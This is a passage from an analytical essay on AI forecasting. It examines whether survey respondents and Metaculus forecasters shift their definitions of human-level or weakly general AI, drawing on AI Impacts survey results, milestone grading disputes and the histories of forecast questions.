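The order of the questions is a better candidate explanation for the gap. Before the FAOL question, respondents forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Their most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, followed by jobs in the sciences. Having just thought about the hardest job to automate, they may have taken "all occupations" literally. HLMI respondents read "every task" without this preparation, so some may have thought of typical tasks and answered an easier question than the one asked, which would explain part of the gap. AI Impacts could test this by showing a random half of respondents the same list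 of jobs before the HLMI question.

Respondents may also have misread FAOL as requiring companies to replace their workers, despite the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes this mistake when it describes FAOL as an estimate that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", so researchers filling in a survey could have made it too.

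Random assignment therefore shows that the FAOL questions as a package produce much later dates than the HLMI questions, but not that the word "occupation" does this by itself. This distinction matters less for the question of redefinition, because all of these explanations except disruption, which probably explains little, involve people imagining different events when they read definitions that ought to coincide.

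The same survey contains a smaller example with fewer confounding differences. One question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) was about the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and another was about the chance that human inability to control advanced AI will cause it. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause such an outcome, so it should be no more likely. The median answer was 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrow one. Naming a specific route to disaster apparently made the disaster seem more likely, just as picturing specific jobs may make their automation seem further off.

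In a third approach to human-level AI, respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, which avoids having to define tasks or occupations. Grace and colleagues extrapolated from these answers and got a median of 19 more years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. This agreement doesn't prove that the HLMI date is right, because the extrapolation covers one research area at a time, and the last area to reach human level could take far longer than the typical one.

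The term HLMI has also had more than one meaning. Grace and colleagues adapted it from an earlier survey, in which it meant a machine that could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Their stricter definition required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They pointed out that, other things being equal, the earlier surveys should have produced earlier dates. Anyone who compares HLMI forecasts across these surveys without checking the definitions could mistake the effect of the stricter definition for growing pessimism among researchers.

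### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey's second random assignment varies the form of the question and keeps the definition the same. Half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities form, in which they estimate how many years it will take for the chance of the milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years form, in which they estimate the chance that the milestone arrives within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person uses one form throughout. Both forms collect points on the same curve of probability against time, so it should not matter which one a respondent gets.

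The form of the question affects the forecast a good deal. In the 2023 survey, people asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 2040. People asked for the probability within a given number of years didn't reach 50% until 2057. The published date of 2047 depends on the survey team's choice to weight the two forms equally, which they made without evidence about which form is more accurate.

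The raw answers show the same difference, so it does not come from the way the team fitted curves to them. The median respondent who filled in years gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years. The median respondent who filled in probabilities gave it only a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40. For a narrower milestone, machines that can do the work of a retail salesperson, the median answer from those who filled in probabilities was a 50% chance by 2043. Only about 15% of those who filled in years put the 50% date in 2043 or later. Grace and colleagues found the same kind of effect in all their 2016 forecasting questions and in their pilot studies.

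Nobody has established why. One possible reason is that a sceptic can simply answer 0% in the fixed-years form but has to name a year in the fixed-probabilities form. The median respondent did give FAOL a 0% chance within ten years. The choice of periods may matter too. The HLMI question uses 40 years where the others use 50, because of a mistake in an earlier round that the team kept for consistency.

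Since both groups read the same definition of HLMI, redefinition can't account for the 17-year gap between their forecasts. A better explanation is that many respondents have no settled forecast and construct one from whatever the question gives them. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues count the effect as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also cite a more extreme case, an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of the risk to human existence from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. People gave much lower estimates when they first saw example odds for other unlikely events. AI researchers have more expertise and quantitative training than the average graduate, which may reduce the effect without removing it.

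### How the analysis moves the headline date

The forecast date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Each respondent supplies only three points. The survey team fits a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's points and then averages everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski repeated the analysis of the 2023 survey with different choices at each step.

The combined forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the gamma distributions with curves that match every answer exactly, because most of the original fits were acceptable. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't always pass through three points, and some of the fits were bad. One respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the probability at 99.98%.

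The method of combining people's forecasts matters more. Suppose five researchers put the chance of reaching a milestone by 2040 at 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 32% and the median is 5%. If they put the chance by 2200 at 10%, 90%, 100%, 100% and 100%, the mean is 80% and the median is 100%. In the survey, too, the median starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so a forecast based on medians looks more confident. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very low confidence that it is an improvement. Averaging the years themselves would be useless, because the survey team recorded answers such as "never" as 100 million years. The mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years.

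Adamczewski's other large change was to treat HLMI and FAOL as two descriptions of one event and pool the answers, giving each wording equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

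Adamczewski's rerun of the original method puts FAOL at 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116. The pooled forecast reaches 50% in 2073, 26 years after the usual headline date, although it uses the same survey answers. Most of this shift comes from the pooling, since he found that his other choices had little effect on the 50% year. The pooled forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either separate forecast, because it uses the median, which gives little weight to the minority who think that full automation may never come.

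The pooled date of 2073 is a reasonable compromise if respondents to both questions pictured the same event. But if those asked about FAOL pictured companies actually replacing their workers, 2073 is not an estimate for either event. Adamczewski, who is only moderately confident in pooling, responds that the original analysis already combines two forms of question whose answers differ by many years. That is a fair point about consistency, but the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms at least share a definition. For FAOL, there may be no typical opinion to report, because estimates of its probability by 2080 or 2100 cluster near 0% and near 100%.

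Readers seldom see both forecasts. Adamczewski looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the date most people know as the experts' forecast is the earlier of the survey's two. A writer who reported the FAOL date instead could make the experts' forecast seem about seventy years later.

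The survey team did not make such a switch. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the questions have stayed almost entirely identical so that the rounds can be compared. If redefinition has biased these forecasts, it must be because respondents read the same words differently from one round to the next. If people who answered about HLMI moved only a fifth of the way towards the reading that produces FAOL dates, their forecast would be about 14 years later, enough to cancel the 13-year fall in the HLMI date between 2022 and 2023. The experiments establish that a bias of this size is possible, but only answers from successive rounds can show whether it occurred.

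## Repeated expert surveys

AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with almost the same questions each time. This makes it the closest thing to a natural test of whether researchers change their definitions as AI improves. If they were privately raising their standards while the written definitions stayed the same, their dates for the same milestones should have moved later, especially for milestones that AI had already reached.

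### Who answered, and what they read

In 2016 and 2022, the survey team invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 21% and then 17% responded. In 2023, it invited about 20,000 authors from six venues, and 15% took part. The team sent out the fourth survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026, in AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

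Response rates like these are ordinary for a survey of this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%. Surveys with longer invitation lists had lower rates, and one with a list of over 20,000 would be expected to get about 10%. The people who decline differ a little from those who answer. In 2023, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and they expected HLMI earlier. A representative sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

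Turnover among respondents is a bigger problem for tracking change. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander counts only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 as having also answered in 2016. Nobody can therefore fully separate changes in standards from changes in who responded.

The 2016 questionnaire listed 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay. The team made minor edits to the descriptions before the 2022 round to keep them accurate, and added seven tasks in 2023. It kept every old task, including those that AI had already done. Respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", defined as the point when one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

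A 2019 survey shows why the fixed wording matters. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. But Zhang's team had reworded many questions, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* warns that much of their data is not directly comparable. The 2016 date also depends on how it is calculated. Alexander, who uses the raw median answers, puts it at 2046.

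### What the milestone lists show

Alexander compared the 2016 and 2022 panels item by item, taking for each the median respondent's year for a 50% chance. The 2016 panel did well. It expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023, for instance, and by Alexander's grading AI did. The 2022 panel did much worse on the same list. These are the nine items that Alexander's 2022 table counts as achieved by June 2023:

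| Item | 2016 panel's date | 2022 panel's date | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | 2020.5 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write Python code for algorithms like quicksort | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort lists far longer than any in training | 2021 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2026.5 | 2022 |
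| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2027 | 2022 |
| Answer questions that have no definite right answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |

All nine came earlier than the 2022 panel's median forecast, and eight came before the year by which the panel gave them a 10% chance of happening. Alexander describes these eight as falling outside a 90% confidence interval, but the range from the 10% year to the 90% year covers only 80%.

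The earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024, and Alexander graded the list in 2023, so none of the nine items could have arrived late and the lack of late arrivals means little. Eight of the nine arrived before their 10% year, which is better evidence that the panel was poorly calibrated. With good calibration, only about three of the 32 items should ever have arrived that early. However, one product, ChatGPT, accounts for five of the nine, so the panel's mistakes were not all independent.

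Over the six years between the surveys, the median item's date moved three years later. Of the 32 dates, 27 moved later and five moved earlier. The mean shift was only about one year later because three dates moved much earlier. The panel moved its date for proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals from 2066 to 2037, for matching the best competitors in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, from 2051 to 2027, and for writing a bestseller from 2046 to 2032. These dates should have moved later if researchers had been protecting mathematics and literature as specially human.

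### Why researchers dated finished work in the future

AI had already reached the poker, object grouping and Python code milestones when the 2022 questionnaire went out. The poker program Pluribus beat professional players, including a World Series champion, in 2019, as the 2016 panel had expected. Yet the 2022 panel expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027.

Redefinition is one possible explanation. Respondents may have known about Pluribus but decided that a real test meant entering the World Series of Poker and winning it against a huge field. The item requires only playing "well enough to win", but respondents could have read it as requiring an actual win. The forecast date for poker also slipped by eight years, more than any other on the list.

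The other items don't fit this explanation well. The date for beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as they have played slipped by seven and a half years, even though AI had not done that. The panel put the three already-achieved items three, three and five years away, and the five that ChatGPT was about to achieve between four and a half and ten years away. If success made people read items more strictly, the already-achieved items should have looked further off than similar items that AI had yet to achieve. The date for writing Python code even came forward by a year. With so few items, the panel may still have read the poker item more strictly, but there is no sign that it did this generally.

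A simpler explanation is that many respondents hadn't heard that AI had already achieved some of the items. Alexander points out that many of them work on things like computer vision or robot arms, and the survey could easily have asked one of them about poker. In 2022, AI Impacts told respondents that the questionnaire would take around 15 minutes and asked for their "current best guesses", so few are likely to have looked anything up. A few did answer zero for items that AI had achieved.

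Respondents may also have known that the tasks were already done but suspected a trick. Someone who sees a finished task on a list of future achievements may assume they have misunderstood it and name a later year. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after the survey closed, and the judges whom Alexander cites ruled that it met five more items. Nobody had publicly achieved these when the respondents answered, so they had no reason to suspect a trick, yet the dates they gave for these items were just as far off. Suspicion therefore can't be the main cause.

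Alexander says the right answer for those five items was three months. Under the survey's definition it was zero, because a task counted as feasible if a leading lab could do it within a year, and OpenAI did these within three months. This makes the panel's error slightly larger and suggests that some respondents ignored the definition and instead forecast when they would see a finished product. That would push their dates later by up to a year, but not by five or ten years.

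Alexander explains Platt's law by suggesting that people choose a number of years for the impression it gives, not from a calculation. Thirty years is far enough away that nobody will ask which line of research will get there, and close enough to interest the listener. For narrow tasks, someone might say "six years" to convey that a problem is hard but that good people are working on it. Someone who reasons like this will say six years in 2016 and again in 2022. If AI does the task in 2023, the 2016 answer will look prescient and the 2022 answer foolish, even though both came from the same habit.

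If the panels had followed Platt's law exactly, every date would have moved six years later. The median date moved three, so Alexander places the respondents about halfway between Platt's law and fixed dates. In 2016 the median answer was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 items. In 2022 it was exactly five years for 16 of them and exactly ten for another six. Eight items went from ten years to five, so their dates moved by only one year, from 2026 to 2027. Researchers had evidently noticed that AI was getting closer, but they still answered in round numbers, which were too coarse to show that some tasks were months away or already done.

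Even without Platt's law, it would be reasonable for forecasts to move somewhat later, because the median predicted date shifts as time passes without the event happening. That could justify a later date for laundry, which AI had not mastered, but not for poker, which it had.

Ignorance combined with round-number guessing explains the 2022 list better than redefinition does. AI Impacts could easily check this by asking, after each date, whether AI has already done the task and, if not, what is missing. The answers would help separate respondents who redefine the task ("Pluribus never entered the tournament") from those who don't know what AI has done ("I don't follow poker"). The team already asks test respondents to think aloud about what the questions mean before a survey round. If it kept these interviews and repeated them on the same items every round, it could also see whether people's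 interpretations change.

### How much the grades depend on the judge

All of this depends on someone deciding which tasks AI has done, and Alexander's two tables are inconsistent on this. The table for the 2016 panel lists AI as having learned to build a 3D model of a scene from a video and to transcribe varied accents as well as a person can. The table for the 2022 panel lists both tasks as not yet done.

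Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded the same list a few months before Alexander. He found ten items achieved, but put the true number anywhere from seven to fifteen. The two men agree on most of the list and differ on at most three items:

| | Levermore | Alexander, 2016 table | Alexander, 2022 table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D model from a video | Achieved | Achieved | Not achieved |
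| Transcribing accents | Achieved | Achieved | Not achieved |
| High school essay | Not achieved | Achieved | Achieved |
| Total achieved | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 2016 panel's Brier score | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The two gradings may differ on the essay because OpenAI released GPT-4 between them. Alexander's own dating is also slightly inconsistent, since he dates the essay to 2023 in his table but says in his introduction that AI was writing high school essays in 2022.

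The last row of the table gives average Brier scores over the 32 items for all three sets of grades, calculated with Levermore's method. A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% on every item would score 0.25. Levermore used the probabilities for five and a half years after the 2016 survey, leaving a further year because a "feasible" task is one that a lab could do within a year. He mostly rounded down to the nearest probability that respondents had been asked about. For example, if the panel gave 10% by year five and 50% by year ten, he counted this as 10%.

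If the panel gave an item a 10% chance, its penalty is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 when the judge decides that AI has done it and 0.1² = 0.01 when the judge decides it hasn't. Averaged over 32 items, changing that one grade moves the panel's score by 0.025. The first version of Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* gave the panel a score of 0.19. Two days later he changed his mind about two items, beating the best StarCraft players and explaining moves in a game, and the score became 0.21. The StarCraft forecast was 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.25 either way, so the whole change came from his view of what counts as explaining a move.

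Levermore also calculated what the 2016 panel would have scored if it had expected everything 1.2 times later or 1.2 times sooner. The scores were 0.25 and 0.24, both worse than the score for the dates it actually gave. Randomly shuffling the dates among the items gave a score of 0.31, which suggests that the panel had some idea of which tasks would come first, though he shuffled only once. For the 2022 panel, Alexander found a correlation of just 0.1 to 0.2 between the order it expected and what AI actually did. Alexander's two tables give the panel scores that are 0.05 apart, a bigger difference than the 0.03 or 0.04 that Levermore got by shifting the dates. Two panels' scores can therefore be safely compared only if both use the same set of grades.

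Even whether the 2016 panel was too optimistic or too pessimistic depends on how its forecasts are graded. Alexander says the panel predicted six items too early and six too late, and so had no consistent bias. If he had graded video and transcription as he did in his 2022 table, only four items would have arrived earlier than the panel predicted. By the dates in his 2016 table, at least seven items were also later than predicted, including phone banking, laundry and the video game Angry Birds. On those figures, the panel was a little too optimistic.

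Short labels can also make an item easier to satisfy. Alexander's list has AI beating "the best humans" in a five-kilometre race, while Levermore's table has it beating "a human". Levermore graded from fuller descriptions, but anyone who reused only the labels would be grading an easier test than the one the panel forecast.

### The 13-year fall in the HLMI date

The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, and then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. AI Impacts didn't change the definition. Grace and colleagues found that the switch from two venues to six had no notable effect on opinion. Changes to the analysis don't explain the fall either, because corrections moved the 2022 date by only a year, from 2059 to 2060.

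The form of the question doesn't explain why the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was shorter in 2023 than in 2022. Asking people to estimate probabilities for set years produces later dates, yet the people asked this way in 2023 still put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the two question groups combined in 2022.

Respondents did have new evidence. ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude all came out between the two surveys. The size of the fall looks less odd as a proportion of the time remaining:

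| Forecast | Years away in 2022 | Years away in 2023 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 7 | 4 | 43% |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 38 | 24 | 37% |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 142 | 93 | 35% |

In the threshold model, if people come to expect progress about one and a half times as fast, every wait shrinks by about a third, so the longest waits lose the most years. The survey forecasts roughly fit this pattern. The expected dates for the 32 narrow tasks, which were much closer, moved only one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Since over a year had passed between the surveys, the average wait for these tasks fell by about two years.

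Looser standards could also have moved the forecast dates earlier. A researcher impressed by a fluent chatbot might have started to read "every task" as every task one can do by typing. The survey results don't rule this out, but looser standards would have had to shorten the expected waits for HLMI and FAOL by nearly the same proportion, even though people read the two definitions very differently. Faster expected progress is the simpler explanation. In either case, the AI effect predicts the opposite result. Researchers should have adopted a stricter standard for human-level AI after the most famous AI release to date, and the vaguest milestones should have moved earlier by less than the exact ones, or moved later, but they moved earlier by decades.

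Readers of a survey can substitute a different definition of a milestone from the one respondents used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* correctly reports that the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 2060 to 2047, but describes HLMI as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That much easier definition comes from an older survey. Anyone who used it to score the 2047 forecast could judge the forecast years too late, even if it was correct under the definition respondents were given.

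### The open-problem item and the proofs of 2026

The tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023 included solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics" such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Respondents in 2023 put the task 27 years away, in about 2050, further off than any other task on the list. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the median was about 2054 in the December 2024 round.

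The forecast date moved about four years later during a year of fast progress, which left it thirty years away, the same distance as in Platt's law. This may not mean that the definition of intelligence tightened, because different people answered and four years is a small change for a forecast this distant. The two dates may also come from different calculations, since Grace and colleagues average whole probability curves while Todd refers to a median estimate.

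Todd reports that in September 2026 OpenAI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so even without that result, the survey panel's forecast from less than two years earlier was off by about 28 years.

The item leaves several things open, and a judge could date the achievement differently depending on how they settle them:

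- The words "such as" make a Millennium Prize problem an example, not a requirement. Any long-standing problem of similar standing would do, so AI may have met the item before September.
- "Problems" is plural. A judge who insists on more than one would wait until October.
- The task only has to be feasible, meaning that a lab could do it within a year. If OpenAI did solve the Navier–Stokes problem by September 2026, the task was arguably feasible in autumn 2025, less than a year after the survey.
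- Todd notes that formal validation of the Navier–Stokes result could take several years. A judge who waited for the prize money would pick a later date, but the item is about solving the problem and doesn't mention an award.
- Nothing in the item specifies how much help people may give.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) covers a looser version of the milestone that allows human help. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. This forecast was far too cautious, even though it was earlier than the AI Impacts date. An easier milestone should have an earlier date, but the two panels also consist of different people.

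Todd made the same mistake, despite expecting faster progress than most forecasters did. He had given such a result a 7% chance by December 2027. He says he hadn't expected AI to master hard problems with known answers so quickly, and thought there might be a larger gap between solving those and having new insights. Neither reason concerns what counts as solving a problem. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough, in a July 2025 forecast that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

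Different readings of the item change the date of the achievement by about a year, or by a few years if one waits for validation, but none brings it near 2054. To defend the panel's forecast, a judge would have to reject the Navier–Stokes solution and rule that none of the hundreds of other open problems counts.

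## Question histories on forecasting platforms

AI Impacts surveys mostly new people in each round, so nobody can use its results to track one person's standards over time. Forecasting websites come closer to allowing this because they keep a question open for years under written resolution criteria and let forecasters revise their answers at any time. If forecasters' standards rise, their predicted dates should get later.

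Metaculus, the best-known of these sites, scores its volunteers' forecasts when a question resolves. Its record on AI is useful but weaker than its record elsewhere. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, who compared the site's forecasts on 1,373 yes-or-no questions with a simple formula that predicts from past frequencies. Metaculus outscored the formula by 1.25 on all the questions and by 0.88 on the 56 about AI. Grilo's set includes short-range questions, such as whether Google would release a certain product by April. The site's two most popular AI questions, on when "general" AI will arrive, are much harder to resolve.

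### Four tests and one system

The older of the two dates from 18 January 2020, when Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked for the date on which such a system would be devised, tested and publicly announced. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria in full. The system has to:

- reliably pass the kind of Turing test used for the Loebner Prize's silver medal, an award for a chatbot that judges can't tell from a person;
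- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader needs common sense to interpret;
- match the 75th percentile of human students, which was 600 points in 2016, on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

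One integrated system has to do all four tasks. It should be able to explain its answer to an exam question, for example, or describe what it sees in the game. Without this condition, a company could combine four specialised programs and claim success.

The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or when its developers make a "confident credible statement" that it could meet the criteria. If people disagree, Anthony and two AI experts he chooses vote. The answer is then the date when somebody first publicly described the system and its capabilities. For example, a panel in 2028 could decide that a system announced in 2025 had qualified all along. Whether the answer would be 2025 depends on how much of the system's ability the developers had described at the time.

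### The median from 2020 to 2026

The median is the date by which the site's combined forecast gives the event a 50% chance of happening. According to Alexander, it started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Forecasters then added back about 15 years, "for approximately no reason", before moving the date even earlier around April 2022. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly changed it.

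Most commenters attributed the 2022 fall to Google's language model PaLM. PaLM had no important new design, but Google trained it with more computing power, and it improved about as much as earlier research had predicted. One forecaster wrote that Google could now turn its money into smarter AI almost automatically. A month later DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Another forecaster, one of the site's top 100, thought the sudden change was indefensible because the earlier dates had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field". Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, suggested that famous releases often just prompt people to rethink old forecasts.

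Redefinition would explain this path only if forecasters loosened their standards in 2020, tightened them within a year and loosened them again in 2022. A simpler explanation is that they overreacted to GPT-3, drifted back and then took PaLM as confirmation. The long period of little change after ChatGPT is also hard to explain by the AI effect, which should have been strongest when millions of people first talked to a fluent machine.

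More recently, the date moved later for about a year and a half, then moved earlier. The table compares it with the date for the site's harder question on "general AI" (number 5121).

| When | Weakly general AI | Time away | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 30 May 2027 | 29 months | 2031 |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months | June 2033 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months | February 2033 |
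| Second half of 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 11–14 months | 8 November 2030 |

The latest forecasts come from a Metaculus list that still shows both questions as open. Between December 2024 and June 2026, the forecast date for weakly general AI moved almost 13 months later, although AI was improving quickly. In March 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, noted a similar shift over a longer period. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports his remark, citing a post by Stefan Schubert, that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT.

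The median had once been much earlier. When a trader on Manifold, a website where people bet play money, opened the market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. The Metaculus question had not resolved by that date.

### Which tests AI had passed

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that a month before that remark, Mollick had argued that only one of the four tests, the Atari game, was left. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with passing the Winograd test and GPT-4 with passing the SAT.

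He lists three models, but the criteria require a single model. That is easy to fix, because a newer model can usually do what an older one did. GPT-3 is a poor choice for the Winograd test because it scored below 80% on Winogrande, the criteria's example data set. Later models have passed 90%.

GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in SAT mathematics, well above the 600 that the question gives as a guide, but it may not meet the SAT requirement. The question allows no more than nine SAT exams in a model's training data. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, but a model trained on much of the internet has very likely been trained on more than nine. The limit made sense in 2020, when it would have stopped someone from training a narrow program on old papers. Today's models can't meet it by getting better at mathematics. A company would have to filter old exams out of its training data and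 train a new model, and nobody has a reason to spend the money.

In its summary of Mollick's list, Blockchain.News also gives the SAT criterion as "75%", when the criterion is the 75th percentile of students, and leaves out the limit on exams. People who repeat a milestone from memory tend to drop its awkward conditions, which unintentionally loosens it.

Montezuma's Revenge is the clearest gap. The player has to fetch keys and avoid traps for a long time before scoring, so a program that learns from points gets little guidance. DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human score in 2020, but it needed billions of frames of practice, while a hundred hours at 60 frames a second is about 22 million frames. Agent57 also couldn't answer exam questions or hold a conversation.

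People had anticipated this. Andy Matuschak, who called GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI", thought a suitably tuned version could meet the other criteria but was unsure about the game. A trader on the Manifold market bet against 2025 because of the game and the requirement for a unified system. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes its author's attempt, partly prompted by this question, to get OpenAI's computer-controlling agent, Operator, to play games. He thought the question had been "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and that the game was keeping it open.

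### The Loebner Prize and GPT-4.5

Anthony's Turing test criterion depends on the Loebner Prize, a defunct annual chatbot contest last held in 2019. The contest reserved a silver medal for the first chatbot to pass as human in a text conversation, but never awarded it. The criterion doesn't specify the length of the conversation, the number of judges or the pass mark, because the prize was supposed to supply them.

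A related Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), depended on the prize itself. It opened in September 2021, two years after the last contest, and its five forecasters gave a median of July 2031. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous on 14 March 2025, so none of them received a score. Anthony's question is safer because a test "of the type" that would win the prize can still take place without the prize, though somebody now has to decide which tests are of that type.

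Metaculus' *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* drew far more interest. By December 2024, 791 people had made forecasts, and the combined forecast stood at 60%. Metaculus had closed the question to new forecasts but had not yet resolved it.

The best candidate for a pass of the Turing test is a 2025 experiment that used Turing's format of one judge, one human and one machine. eWeek's *OpenAI Model Fools People Into Thinking It’s Human 73% of Exchanges* reports that judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had told the model to play a human character. In an earlier and simpler experiment, where judges spoke to only one partner and said whether it was human, they accepted GPT-4 as human 54% of the time.

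The conversations lasted only five minutes. A trader on the Manifold market *AGI When?* noted that its rules require at least two hours, but still thought the study was strong evidence that AI could pass the full test or soon would. Some of the later Metaculus questions also have the two-hour rule, but Anthony's question doesn't. Anyone who rejects GPT-4.5 on Anthony's question because the conversations were too short is applying a stricter rule from another question, an easy mistake when all of them are known as AGI questions.

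Even without the two-hour rule, it is unclear whether GPT-4.5 met the criterion. It probably did on a generous reading and not on a strict one, and only Anthony's panel could choose between the two. Anthony asks for a system that passes "reliably", and one study with ordinary participants doesn't show how GPT-4.5 would do against judges who know its weaknesses. The post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) called this the hardest of the four tests because it is the only adversarial one, in which the judges adapt to whatever the machine does.

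The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell raised a different objection in the journal Science. eWeek quotes her as saying that fluent language, "like playing chess, is not conclusive proof of general intelligence". She may well be right, but her point concerns what a pass would mean and can't help decide whether GPT-4.5 passed.

Some people loosened their view instead. Turing predicted in 1950 that within about 50 years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. In the discussion *Large language models pass the Turing test*, a commenter who learned how modest these terms were conceded that AI had passed, but still found the stricter Metaculus version useful. This seems the right way to treat both tests. Turing's forecast was for a five-minute test, and it was too optimistic by about 25 years. It is also fair to ask about a longer test,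 but the result wouldn't change how accurate his forecast was.

### Why the date moved later

There is little sign of an edit to the criteria that could explain the delay. Early copies of the question define "an artificial general intelligence", and an old web address for it still contains that phrase. By March 2023, the text defined only an "AI system", and the title referred to "weakly general" AI. The new name was probably meant to distinguish the question from the harder one on general AI. The tests did not change, as copies from before and after the renaming both include the limit of ten SAT exams, the 24 rooms and the 100 hours. A few quotations on internet forums leave out the Winograd test, but other copies with the same wording include it, so the omissions look like copying errors. The only real edit, which made the title more modest, came well before the delay of 2025 and 2026.

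Forecasters' comments mostly suggest that they did not start to read the same criteria more strictly. A 2023 post named the Turing test as the hardest item, and by 2026 Mollick was counting it as done. Commenters complained that technicalities were holding the question open, not that AI was getting credit too easily. A majority who did not comment may have tightened their standards, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

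Some forecasters may instead have read the criteria properly for the first time. Details such as the limit on SAT exams hardly mattered in 2020, when the median date was 35 years away, but they could decide the answer once it was two years away. A forecaster who had been predicting the arrival of AGI in a general sense, and then noticed that the criteria included an Atari game, would move the date later without changing any standard.

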